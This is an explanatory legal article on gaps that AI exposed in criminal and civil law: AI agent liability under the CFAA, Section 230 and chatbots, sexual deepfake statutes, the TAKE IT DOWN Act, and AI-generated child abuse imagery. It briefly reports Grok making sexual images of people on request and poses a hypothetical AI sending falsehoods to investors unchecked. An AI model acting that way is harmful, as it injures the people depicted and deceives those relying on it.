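# AI harms that existing law did not cover, and how the gaps were closed

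## Why a harmful act can fall outside the law

A liability gap is a harm for which no one is answerable under existing criminal or civil law. Artificial intelligence (AI) has exposed several since 2017, when hobbyists on Reddit began using machine-learning software to paste women's faces into pornographic videos. Later systems copied people's voices, produced false accusations against living people, held conversations with suicidal teenagers and carried out computer tasks that nobody had asked for. Some victims and prosecutors could find no law that applied.

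The Law Commission, the public body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, used the same term in a July 2025 discussion paper. According to Legal Cheek (2025), the Commission meant cases where "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. A natural person is a human being, and a legal person is an entity such as a company. AI systems are neither, so no court can fine one or order it to pay.

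A patch is a new statute, agency ruling or court decision that brings a previously uncovered harm under the law. The patch lag is the time from the first documented harm to the first patch in force. The lag depends partly on whether the gap is in criminal or civil law, because criminal courts have much less freedom than civil courts to extend the law to new kinds of harm.

### Elements and mental states

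A criminal offence is defined by a list of facts, called elements, and the prosecution must prove every one. Theft, roughly, is taking someone else's property without permission, meaning to keep it. A person who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake is not a thief, because they did not mean to keep someone else's property. The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, lists a basis for federal jurisdiction, the prohibited conduct and a mental state among the core components of a federal crime.

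The mental state is the intent, knowledge, recklessness or carelessness that the law requires of the wrongdoer. Someone who throws a brick off a roof at a passer-by intends the injury. Someone who tosses bricks down without looking, knowing that the street is busy, is reckless, and a builder who tosses them down without ever thinking about the street is careless. *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021) describes the required mental state as the part of a crime that makes punishment deserved. A few offences don't require one. They mostly concern things like explosives and toxic substances, whose evident danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law*, alerts people that rules probably apply.

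A claim can fail because a single element required by the law is missing. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent (a system that takes actions with little human direction) shopped on Amazon.com for its users. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, a criminal statute that also allows private suits. A trial judge barred the agent from the site while the case continued. On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the statute requires the defendant to have "accessed" a computer, and that the judges held that the user had done so and Perplexity had not. The court wrote that the agent, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes"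 (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon's objection to the visits therefore did not matter for this claim. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### No punishment without an earlier law

Criminal courts cannot punish an act that was legal when it was committed. The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing retroactive criminal laws. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and Germany, contains the same ban, as does Germany's constitution.

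The ban limits judges as well as legislators. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned the trespass convictions of two Black students who had sat down in a drugstore restaurant in South Carolina and stayed after the manager told them to leave. The state's statute forbade entering land after a warning, but the state's highest court had interpreted it to cover staying after a warning. The Supreme Court held that the students could not have foreseen that interpretation. A related principle, the rule of lenity, directs American judges to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit invoked this rule in Amazon's suit even though nobody faced prosecution, because, as McCarthy notes, Amazon's reading might have made ordinary users of AI agents criminals.

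When a new kind of harm exposes a gap in the law, the person who caused it usually escapes the charge that would fit best, and a new offence protects only later victims. Prosecutors can still try related offences such as harassment or fraud, but they must prove every element of the offence they charge.

### Tort law stretches further

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue for damages. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures built much of it, case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). When a court recognises a new tort rule, it normally applies the rule to the case in front of it, so even the first victim can win.

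Negligence is the most common tort. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury that the law recognises. Even when a defendant caused the injury, they are typically liable only if it could reasonably have been anticipated. Anyone who makes or runs a system with unpredictable behaviour can therefore argue that they could not have anticipated the injury.

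Strict liability is liability without proof of intent or carelessness. Its best-known form is product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The injured person must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have justified this partly by arguing that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can.

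Product liability is also the standard example of how far judges can change the law. Injured buyers once had to sue for breach of warranty, which covered only repair or replacement, or prove negligence, which was difficult. According to Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, courts moved rapidly to strict liability in the 1960s, and in 1964 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of case law carry great weight with judges, endorsed the change. Some lawyers conclude from this kind of flexibility that general law already suffices for AI. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes a position close to that view on negligence, namely that a person who harms another through careless use of an AI tool may be liable under existing principles.

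### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 US provision, also limits claims about online content by shielding online services from liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The shield does not cover content that the service helped to create. Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site was immune for an open text box in which users described the flatmate they wanted, even if some descriptions were discriminatory, but not for a search system it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

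Nobody designed that test for chatbots, and there are two views of how it applies to them. On one view, the provider's software composes the text, so the provider is its creator and is not protected. On the other, the output derives entirely from the user's prompt and third-party text, so a chatbot resembles a search engine. The first view looks stronger when the model produces a claim that appears in no source. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, and noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had not even raised it as a defence in a pending suit. The law was still unclear in January 2026, when Reason published *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). The law professor Eric Goldman, whom the article quotes, has suggested that courts might end up treating the model and the user as co-creators,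 a status with no clear precedent.

A company that loses Section 230 protection is not automatically liable, because the claimant must still prove every element of a tort. The Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a decision arising from thousands of suits over social media design, that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. The dispute began with motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case because the claim fails even if the alleged facts are true. In that court's territory, a company that loses such a motion on Section 230 grounds must now generally litigate to final judgment before it can appeal.

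### Five assumptions in older laws

Legislators and judges who worked before generative AI could take certain facts for granted, and they built those facts into the elements.

Intimate-image laws, which forbid sharing sexual images of a person without consent, developed in response to leaked photographs and recordings, and rested on the assumption that an image records a real event. A deepfake does not, because it is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that falsely shows a real person. *US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms* (Williams, 2024) counted 49 states with a ban on sharing intimate images without consent, but only 21 with a law on intimate deepfakes of adults. Prosecutors in New York faced this problem in the case of Patrick Carey, who had posted sexual deepfakes of women he knew from school.

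Lawmakers who banned child sexual abuse material (CSAM) assumed that making the image harmed a real child. Much of the case for banning it outright, including private possession, rests on the abuse it records. An image generator can produce such a picture of a child who does not exist.

Under older law, a speaker is a human being with a mental state. Fraud requires that somebody knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was. The Law Commission considered a company that lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised. If the system sends falsehoods and "no humans checked the outputs before they were sent", as PPC Land quotes the Commission's paper, no employee knew of them. Recklessness is also hard to prove because it depends on what risk the company was aware of.

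Dangerous products used to be physical objects. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that strict liability under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers an AI system that forms part of a tangible product, and that the Law Commission is reviewing the status of "pure software". The same program might therefore be subject to strict liability when it is built into a car but not when it runs on a website.

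Finally, the law assumes that someone decided on the harmful act. Legal responsibility typically falls on the person or company whose voluntary act or failure to act caused the harm, according to Pinsent Masons, which draws on the Taskforce's work. Autonomous systems do not fit easily with that premise. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes how courts deal with harm from things that don't make decisions: they trace it to a person, such as a car's manufacturer or a dog's owner, or call it an "act of god". An employer is liable for an employee's torts, but an AI agent is not an employee and, under present law, cannot commit a tort. John Hinderaker, one of the judges who heard Perplexity's appeal in the Amazon case, asked "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia, and remarked that the 1986 hacking law was "not really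 built" for AI.

### Three kinds of gap

When one of these assumptions fails, the result can be any of three different problems, and they need different repairs.

Sometimes the law's wording does not cover the conduct. Texas defined a deepfake as a video, so according to Williams, a woman whose profile photograph had been turned into a sexual still image probably had no remedy there in September 2024, though she probably had one in California. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers only intimate deepfakes. A legislature can close a gap like this by adding words to the statute, and the main drawback is the time this takes.

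In other cases the law clearly forbids the conduct, but no one can be held liable. Lying to investors is unlawful, but in the Law Commission's example no person lied. Section 230 can have the same result when the person who posted something can't be traced and the service that carried it is immune. Forbidding more kinds of conduct doesn't close this gap. Closing it means deciding who should be liable (the developer, the company that runs the system, or the user) and whether liability should require a mental state such as intent.

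The hardest gaps to close are those where the law covers the conduct but the Constitution protects it. The tort of defamation penalises speech for its content (a false statement that harms someone's reputation), so the First Amendment limits when a claimant may sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* notes that even if Section 230 were fully repealed, free-speech protections might still block some claims, though probably fewer than are blocked now. *United States v. Anderegg*, a prosecution over AI-generated sexual images of children who do not exist, also involved a constitutional defence. An ordinary statute cannot remove constitutional protection, so legislators can only draft narrower laws and wait to see what the courts accept.

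### A worked example

Suppose a state passed this law in 2014: "A person commits an offence who, intending to cause distress, shares a photograph or film of another person's intimate parts without that person's consent." Daniel copies a holiday photo in which his colleague Ruth is fully dressed and runs it through an app that replaces her clothes with a computer-generated naked body. He posts the result in the office group chat with a caption mocking her.

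| Element | Evidence | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Daniel posted the file to the group | Yes |
| A photograph or film | The file began as a photograph, and software then altered it | Arguable |
| Of another person's intimate parts | The naked body is the software's invention; Ruth's own body is not in the picture | No |
| Without consent | Ruth knew nothing about it | Yes |
| Intending to cause distress | The caption | Yes |

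Daniel should be acquitted, although Ruth's humiliation may be as great as if the picture were real. A sympathetic judge might accept the picture as a "photograph", but reading "of another person's intimate parts" as "of what looks like another person's intimate parts" would add words the legislature never enacted, and the rule of lenity favors the defendant. If Daniel had made the picture from a typed description alone, the photograph element would also have failed.

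The obvious fix is to extend the law to any image that "appears to show" a person's intimate parts. The change would apply only to what Daniel did after it took effect, and its wording could create new gaps. Williams reports that California and Minnesota require a deepfake to be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, so the law may not cover a crude picture or one with "fake" written across it. Hawaii requires an intent to do substantial harm or to take revenge, which may exclude the many people who make sexual deepfakes of celebrities and maintain that they admire them. Washington and Iowa don't require that intent.

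Ruth can sue without waiting for the legislature to act. American law recognizes the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which consists of extreme and outrageous conduct meant to cause severe mental anguish and does not require a photograph. But a suit might not help her much. In Bloomberg Government's *Deepfakes Are Hard to Punish* (2025), the lawyer Brent Yamashita estimated the wait for a civil trial at eighteen months or more. An order against Daniel also would not stop anyone else in the group chat from passing the picture on.

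## Sexual deepfakes of adults

From about August 2019 until a few hours before his arrest on 5 September 2021, Patrick Carey posted faked sexual pictures of women he knew from MacArthur High School in Levittown, New York, on a pornographic website. He took ordinary photographs, some dating from middle school, from their social media accounts and put the women's faces on other women's bodies in pornographic images. He also posted many of their full names, addresses and telephone numbers, and urged other users to harass them. There were 14 victims, according to an announcement by the Nassau County district attorney, Anne Donnelly, reproduced in Long Island Business' *Seaford Man Sentenced to Jail and 10 Years’ Probation as Sex Offender*. Some suspected Carey because they had received notifications that he was taking screenshots of photographs that later appeared, altered, on the site. Donnelly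 (2024) wrote in a Newsday essay that he had used "widely available mobile editing software".

Detectives traced most of the posts to three usernames that Carey controlled, but prosecutors had no charge for the faked pictures. LIHerald's *Donnelly proposes new legislation following Seaford man's sentencing for 'deepfake' porn* quotes Donnelly as saying that making a fake sexual image "is not a criminal offense in New York state". But in November 2020 another woman had told the police that the same website carried a sexually explicit picture of her, taken when she was underage. That picture was authentic, as Audacy's *LI man, 22, gets 6-month sentence for making deepfake porn* notes, so existing child-protection statutes covered it.

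In December 2022 Carey pleaded guilty to promoting a sexual performance by a child, stalking, aggravated harassment as a hate crime and endangering the welfare of a child. In April 2023 a judge sentenced him to six months in jail and ten years' probation, and he had to register as a sex offender. Donnelly attributed the sentence to the one underage picture. Mohlin (2025) goes further in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, a survey of state deepfake statutes, describing everything Carey had posted as technically legal until prosecutors identified the underage victim. That seems right for the altered pictures of adults, but the stalking and harassment convictions suggest that older offences covered the campaign around them.

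### The words that failed in New York

New York's legislature had passed an intimate-image law in 2019. It applied to anyone who, intending to cause harm, shared an image that showed another person's "unclothed or exposed intimate part" or showed that person engaging in sexual conduct. The image also had to have been "taken under circumstances" in which the person had "a reasonable expectation that the image would remain private". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1042A* (2023) prints the old text and the changes to it.

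Carey's pictures failed all those tests. The naked bodies belonged to other women, and his victims had never engaged in the conduct shown. Nobody had taken the pictures when the victims expected privacy, and Carey had made them from social media photographs.

The amendment changed an image "of" a person to an image "depicting" a person, and added the phrase "including an image created or altered by digitization". It also limited the expectation of privacy requirement to images taken with the person's consent. A prosecutor must now prove instead that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted did not consent to the sharing. According to Plural Policy's *S 1042* (2023), the governor signed the amendment on 29 September 2023. It took effect on 28 November.

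The new wording would cover what Carey did, but it came too late to apply to him. It would also have added relatively little to his punishment, because the offence is a misdemeanor and he pleaded guilty to felonies. Donnelly's proposed Digital Manipulation Protection Act also made sharing faked pictures of adults a misdemeanor and reserved felonies for some offences involving pictures of children.

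Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, the prosecution must still prove an intent to harm the victim's emotional, financial or physical welfare, so, like Hawaii's law, it may miss people who fake pictures of celebrities they admire. A later bill in the New York State Senate would also cover an intent to "sexually gratify" anyone or to harm the victim's reputation. The current law covers only sharing, so a man who makes a faked picture of a colleague and keeps it on his phone does not commit this offence. Lawyers writing in amNewYork's *The legal reality of fake images* say that making such an image is now a crime as well, but the verbs in the statute are "disseminate" and "publish".

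### From one state to 48

Virginia was the first state to act. In 2019 it added deepfakes to its existing law on nonconsensual pornography, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). California passed a law the same year, but it only let victims sue. Hawaii and Georgia followed in 2021. In 2023 Texas, New York and Minnesota created criminal offences, while Illinois, like California, chose civil remedies. Most states already had an intimate-image law, so legislators could amend a few words instead of writing a new statute. California later amended its criminal law in the same way, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*.

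States then began legislating faster. In January 2024, faked sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on the social network X, and Mohlin reports that their makers probably used a free Microsoft image generator. That year, 22 states passed 29 laws on explicit deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counts 32 states with such laws in January 2025, 45 in July, and 46 by January 2026. By the end of July 2026, 48 states had laws on explicit deepfakes, according to Ryan (2026) in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*.

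That figure overstates the protection for adults, because it includes laws that deal only with sexual images of children. Thirty-six states have laws covering both adults and children, and the other twelve cover only one group, so between 36 and 48 states protect adults. Missouri has no such law for adults. According to Recording Law's *Missouri Deepfake Laws* (2026), an online legal guide, bills on deepfakes of adults failed there in 2024 and again in 2026.

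### What the definitions still miss

The wording of these laws varies so much that a picture that is criminal in one state can be legal in another. Mohlin sorts the definitions by whether they depend on how someone made the picture, how real it looks, or what it shows.

Virginia's law protects a person "whose image was used in creating, adapting, or modifying" the picture. This wording covers face swaps and apps that replace the clothes in a photograph with a naked body. It may not apply if the maker typed a detailed description of a woman into an image generator and never gave it a photograph. Prosecutors could argue that the generator had learned her face from pictures in its training data, which is plausible for Taylor Swift but much less so for a classmate.

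New York defines digitization as altering an image "in a realistic manner" with computer-generated images or with images of someone "other than the person depicted". This covers Carey's face swaps, because the bodies were other people's, but not a picture assembled entirely from photographs of the victim. Vermont borrowed the definition and added a few words to cover alterations that use pictures of the victim too.

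Delaware's definition may be too narrow because it names a technique. It refers to "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology". Makers of early deepfakes relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific one beside it, and Mohlin thinks a court would probably limit "other digital technology" to similar kinds of machine learning. The definition might then not cover pictures made with ordinary editing software, which Carey apparently used.

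Realism tests like California's may not cover labelled fakes, and Louisiana's law explicitly exempts recordings with a clear notice, visible throughout, that the events are not real. A man could post a sexual deepfake of his former girlfriend with "AI-generated" across the bottom without committing an offence under that law. Florida's law provides that a disclaimer "is not a defense". Mohlin prefers Florida's approach, which defines the offence by what the picture shows: the victim with someone else's naked body, with a computer-generated one, or in a sexual act that never took place. On this view, the picture can humiliate the victim even if nobody believes it is real.

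Legislators keep asking for realism, however, because a broader law invites a First Amendment challenge. Indiana's law covers explicit images made or modified with almost any digital tool. In 1984 *The Nation* printed a drawing by David Levine of Henry Kissinger, naked, having sex with a figure whose head was a globe. Mohlin points out that the same cartoon would be illegal in Indiana if the artist had drawn it on a computer. An exception for matters of public concern would probably protect satire better than a realism test, since it would allow the cartoon without also allowing the labelled picture of the former girlfriend.

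A few states now restrict more than the sharing of sexual deepfakes. Michigan's law of August 2025 makes it a misdemeanor merely to create one of an identifiable person if the maker knew or should have known that it would cause harm, and a felony to post it to a website. 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* gives the maximum penalty for the misdemeanor as a year in jail and a $3,000 fine. In 2026, Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, software that makes people in photographs appear nude. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026) says the ban could face free-speech challenges because it restricts access to software rather than directly targeting the unlawful conduct. Whether a company is liable for a general-purpose chatbot that makes such pictures on request, as Grok did in January 2026, is a separate question.

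### The federal crime

The TAKE IT DOWN Act set a national minimum standard. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it, and First Lady Melania Trump later supported it, according to the Free Speech Center's *Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes and revenge porn, passes*. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Its two main parts are a criminal offense, which took effect that day, and a removal duty for online platforms, which took effect a year later. State laws remain in force.

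The U.S. federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls a sexual deepfake a "digital forgery". This is an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, AI or any other technological means. A reasonable person viewing the picture as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Because the definition covers any tool, it avoids Delaware's problem.

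When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the defendant knowingly published a digital forgery of an identifiable person through an online service;
2. that person did not consent to the publication;
3. the picture does not show something that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting;
4. what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
5. the defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

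The last element makes the federal crime wider than New York's. A fan who posts a faked picture of an actress out of admiration can be guilty if it harms her. The maximum sentence for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years in prison, and threatening to publish one in order to extort or distress someone carries up to 18 months. Under the Act, consent to the making of a picture does not establish consent to its publication.

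The federal law leaves some of the same gaps as the state laws. Making a forgery is not a federal crime unless the maker publishes it or threatens to. It is also unclear whether the law covers forgeries labelled as fake. Mohlin observes that the drafters took their definition from an earlier bill, the DEFIANCE Act, but left out a clause under which labelled forgeries still counted. A court could infer that Congress meant to exclude them.

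The Act also does not define "publish", which may cause trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that in dictionaries the word roughly means to make something generally known, so a court could hold that sending a picture to one person by email or direct message is not publishing. At least one federal court has read the word more broadly in a different part of the same statute, to include Twitter's direct messages. If the wording is ambiguous, the rule of lenity favours the defendant. Daniel put his faked picture of Ruth in an office group chat, which falls somewhere between the two readings, so his lawyer would certainly raise the ambiguity.

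### The 48-hour removal duty

Convicting someone over a deepfake does not remove it from the internet. Before 2026, a woman who found a deepfake of herself on a website could ask the site to remove it, but Section 230 generally protected the site if it refused. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to provide a way to request removal and act on requests within 48 hours.

Covered platforms are mainly websites and apps that serve the public and mostly host material from users. Sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images are also covered. Email services and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that mostly carry content they chose themselves, such as a newspaper site with comments under its articles.

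The victim, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed written request. It must identify the picture well enough for the platform to find it, state a good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication, and give contact details. The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". A cropped or recoloured version is not identical, so it may need a separate request.

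The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. A platform that fails to reasonably comply faces the same penalties as a company that breaks an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. Unusually, the FTC's authority here extends to nonprofits.

The removal duty appears to cover deepfakes, though the Act isn't entirely clear. The removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions", but the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction and adds the word "authentic" for real pictures. This reading also fits the title of the Act, where the D in "DOWN" stands for "Deepfakes". The FTC has adopted it, and its advice to the public, which Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) carried in September, lists deepfakes among the images that platforms must remove. The argument against it is that the criminal part has separate offences for "intimate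 visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", and courts usually assume that Congress uses different terms for different things. On that reading, a platform could refuse to remove a fake.

Section 230 may also protect platforms from the removal duty. It has no effect on federal criminal law, but the removal duty is civil, and the Act does not state whether it overrides Section 230. A platform sued by the FTC could argue that Section 230 still protects it. The FTC could reply that Congress is unlikely to have imposed a duty that every platform could ignore. States are in a weaker position, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state law. California, for example, passed a law that would have made platforms block deceptive election material. In August 2025 a federal judge relied on Section 230 to permanently bar the state from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble.

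### Prosecutions and FTC action so far

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. He had harassed former partners and others with calls, voicemails, texts, web posts and threats of violence. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He used them to create more than 700 images to post on a website devoted to child sexual abuse material, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

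Later in the year a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-made abuse images on his devices, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. María Elvira Salazar, who sponsored the bill in the House, celebrated the conviction as a milestone in her office's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

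The case is a weak test of the new crime. The Act's maximum sentence is two years for a forgery of an adult and three for one of a child, so the other charges probably account for most of the 15 years. Like Carey, Strahler had also committed serious offences under laws older than any on deepfakes, and prosecutors could have sent him to prison without the Act. A stronger test would be a defendant who had published one faked picture of one adult and committed no other offence.

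The government has also acted against websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized domains that had carried forged nude images and videos of women, many of them famous, without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The FTC's reported steps so far have been warnings and public advice. The day after the removal duty took effect, Newsroom America reported that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to file a complaint against a platform that had missed the 48-hour deadline. The questions about deepfakes and Section 230 remain unresolved because there has been no contested case.

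### False and political takedown requests

Most of the criticism of the Act concerns the removal duty. A platform risks an FTC penalty if it wrongly leaves a picture up, but the Act protects it if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, based on facts that made a violation apparent. With 48 hours to decide and thousands of requests to review, a cautious company will tend to delete. The Act gives the user who posted the picture no right to contest the decision.

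Someone could exploit this by reporting a lawful picture that they dislike. American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act Addressing Free Speech and Privacy Concerns* says there are "few guardrails against false takedown requests". *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), an analysis on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that the removal system may cover more content than the crime does. This is true in at least one respect, because the Act's exception for matters of public concern applies to the criminal offences but not to the removal duty. A user might therefore be free to post a picture that documents a politician's misconduct, but the social network would still have to remove it on request.

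The objection also had a political version. Before the bill passed, critics warned that the Trump administration's FTC, which would enforce it, could use it against speech the administration disliked. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's objection deserves particular attention because the group campaigns for victims of image-based abuse and wants the pictures removed. It also had the opposite worry, predicting that platforms on good terms with the administration "may feel emboldened to simply ignore reports", and that false reports could bury genuine ones.

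The Act's main safeguards against false requests are the required signature, contact details and statement of good faith. These should deter casual abuse, but probably not a determined person who is willing to lie. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the bill, argues in its *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that the First Amendment already leaves room to restrict obscenity, child abuse material and speech integral to crime, and that limits on nonconsensual intimate images belong in the same framework. This is a reasonable defence of removing the images the Act is aimed at, but a much weaker one when a platform deletes a lawful picture by mistake.

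The federal crime has stronger legal support than the removal duty. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and most of them applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding free-speech test. Like those laws, the federal crime requires a mental state and an identifiable victim, and has an exception for matters of public concern. None of the six state laws contained a comparable removal duty, so the decisions offer little guidance on whether the federal one would survive a challenge.

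### Whether victims can sue

The Act does not let victims sue the person who published the picture. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the association of state attorneys general (NAAG), notes that victims have had a federal right to sue over real intimate images since 2022, when Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act, but that it is unsettled whether this right covers deepfakes. Congress did not add digital forgeries to the 2022 law when it wrote the new crime. As in the dispute over the removal duty, a defendant will argue that the omission was deliberate, and a victim will answer that the 2022 definition was already broad enough.

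The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexual deepfakes their own federal claim, whether or not the picture carried a label. The Senate passed it on 23 July 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By May 2025, members of the next Congress had introduced bills to create or extend such a right. Mohlin's survey, published later that year, still described the DEFIANCE Act as a bill.

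Some states fill the gap with their own civil claims, including California since 2019 and Illinois since 2023. Even a clear right to sue has practical limits. Besides the long wait for a trial, Mohlin points to the expense, the risk of retraumatising the victim, and the chance that she wins but the defendant has no money to pay her.

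## AI-generated sexual images of children who do not exist

Patrick Carey went to jail largely because one of his pictures was an authentic image of a real girl. Prosecutors in Wisconsin have no such picture in their case against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer whom they accuse of using Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, to make sexual images of children. A 2003 federal statute makes it a crime to possess computer-generated images of this kind. But on 25 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the First Amendment protected Anderegg from the possession charge because he had allegedly kept the images in his own home.

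Congress foresaw realistic computer-made images of children, whereas New York's legislators had not foreseen Carey's face swaps. Congress banned such images in 1996, when hardly anyone could have produced one. The Supreme Court struck down that ban, and Congress passed a narrower one in 2003. The Seventh Circuit has now made an exception to the 2003 ban.

### Obscenity and the privacy of the home

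Obscenity is a category of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect. Since *Miller v. California* (1973), a work has been obscene only if it meets three conditions:

1. an average person, judging by the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, a shameful or unhealthy) interest in sex;
2. it shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the law in question specifically defines that conduct;
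3. taken as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Juries apply local standards to the first two conditions but not to the third, so a picture might be obscene in one state and lawful in another.

A person may keep obscene material at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the state had convicted a man of possessing three reels of obscene film that officers found in his house. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the government may not dictate what people read or watch in private at home. It rejected Georgia's argument that the state could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity.

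The right is narrow. In later cases the Court let the government punish people for selling obscene material, moving it across state lines, and even importing it for their own use. So an American may have a right to keep a film that nobody has a right to sell or send to him. The justices also noted in *Stanley* that there might be compelling reasons to override the right for some kinds of material.

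### Why images of real children are different

The Court found such reasons in two cases about real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the defendant sold two films to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court overturned his conviction, partly because the state's law reached material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court upheld the law. It held that sexual images of real children are a separate category that the First Amendment does not protect, even when they are not obscene. Making such an image requires abusing a child, the image permanently records that abuse, and circulating it adds to the harm. Sales also give people a financial motive to abuse more children.

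In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended this reasoning to the home. Police had found four photographs in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court distinguished that case because Georgia had been trying to control what a man thought, while Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for the pictures. It also said that abusers were known to use such images to seduce other children.

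The two decisions rest almost entirely on what happened to the child who was photographed or filmed. Neither case involved an image made without a real child.

### The 1996 ban and the 2002 ruling

Until 1996, federal law defined child pornography as images made using actual minors. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 expanded the definition to include any image, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The broader definition applied to producing, distributing and possessing such images, and prosecutors did not have to prove that an image was obscene.

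The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, sued, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court struck the provision down. Because the ban applied even to material that was not legally obscene, it could have covered serious films in which adult actors play sexually active teenagers; the justices mentioned *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. The government could not rely on *Ferber* and *Osborne*, because those decisions upheld laws that protected children used to make the images, and no children were used to make the images at issue in *Ashcroft*.

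The Court did not rule on a neighbouring provision about "morphing", in which someone alters an innocent picture of a real child to make it sexual, because the challengers had not attacked it. The justices did observe that morphed images affect real children and so are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Lower courts have since consistently read federal law as prohibiting sexual images of an identifiable minor, even altered ones, according to a memorandum prepared for the North Dakota Legislature. An AI-generated sexual image of a real child therefore has much weaker constitutional protection than one of a child the software invented.

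### The PROTECT Act

Congress responded about a year later with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which rewrote the definition of child pornography to cover computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real minor. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* says this change "would again ban some non-obscene child pornography" made without an actual child. To reduce the constitutional risk, the Act gives defendants a complete defence if they can show that nobody used a real child to make the image.

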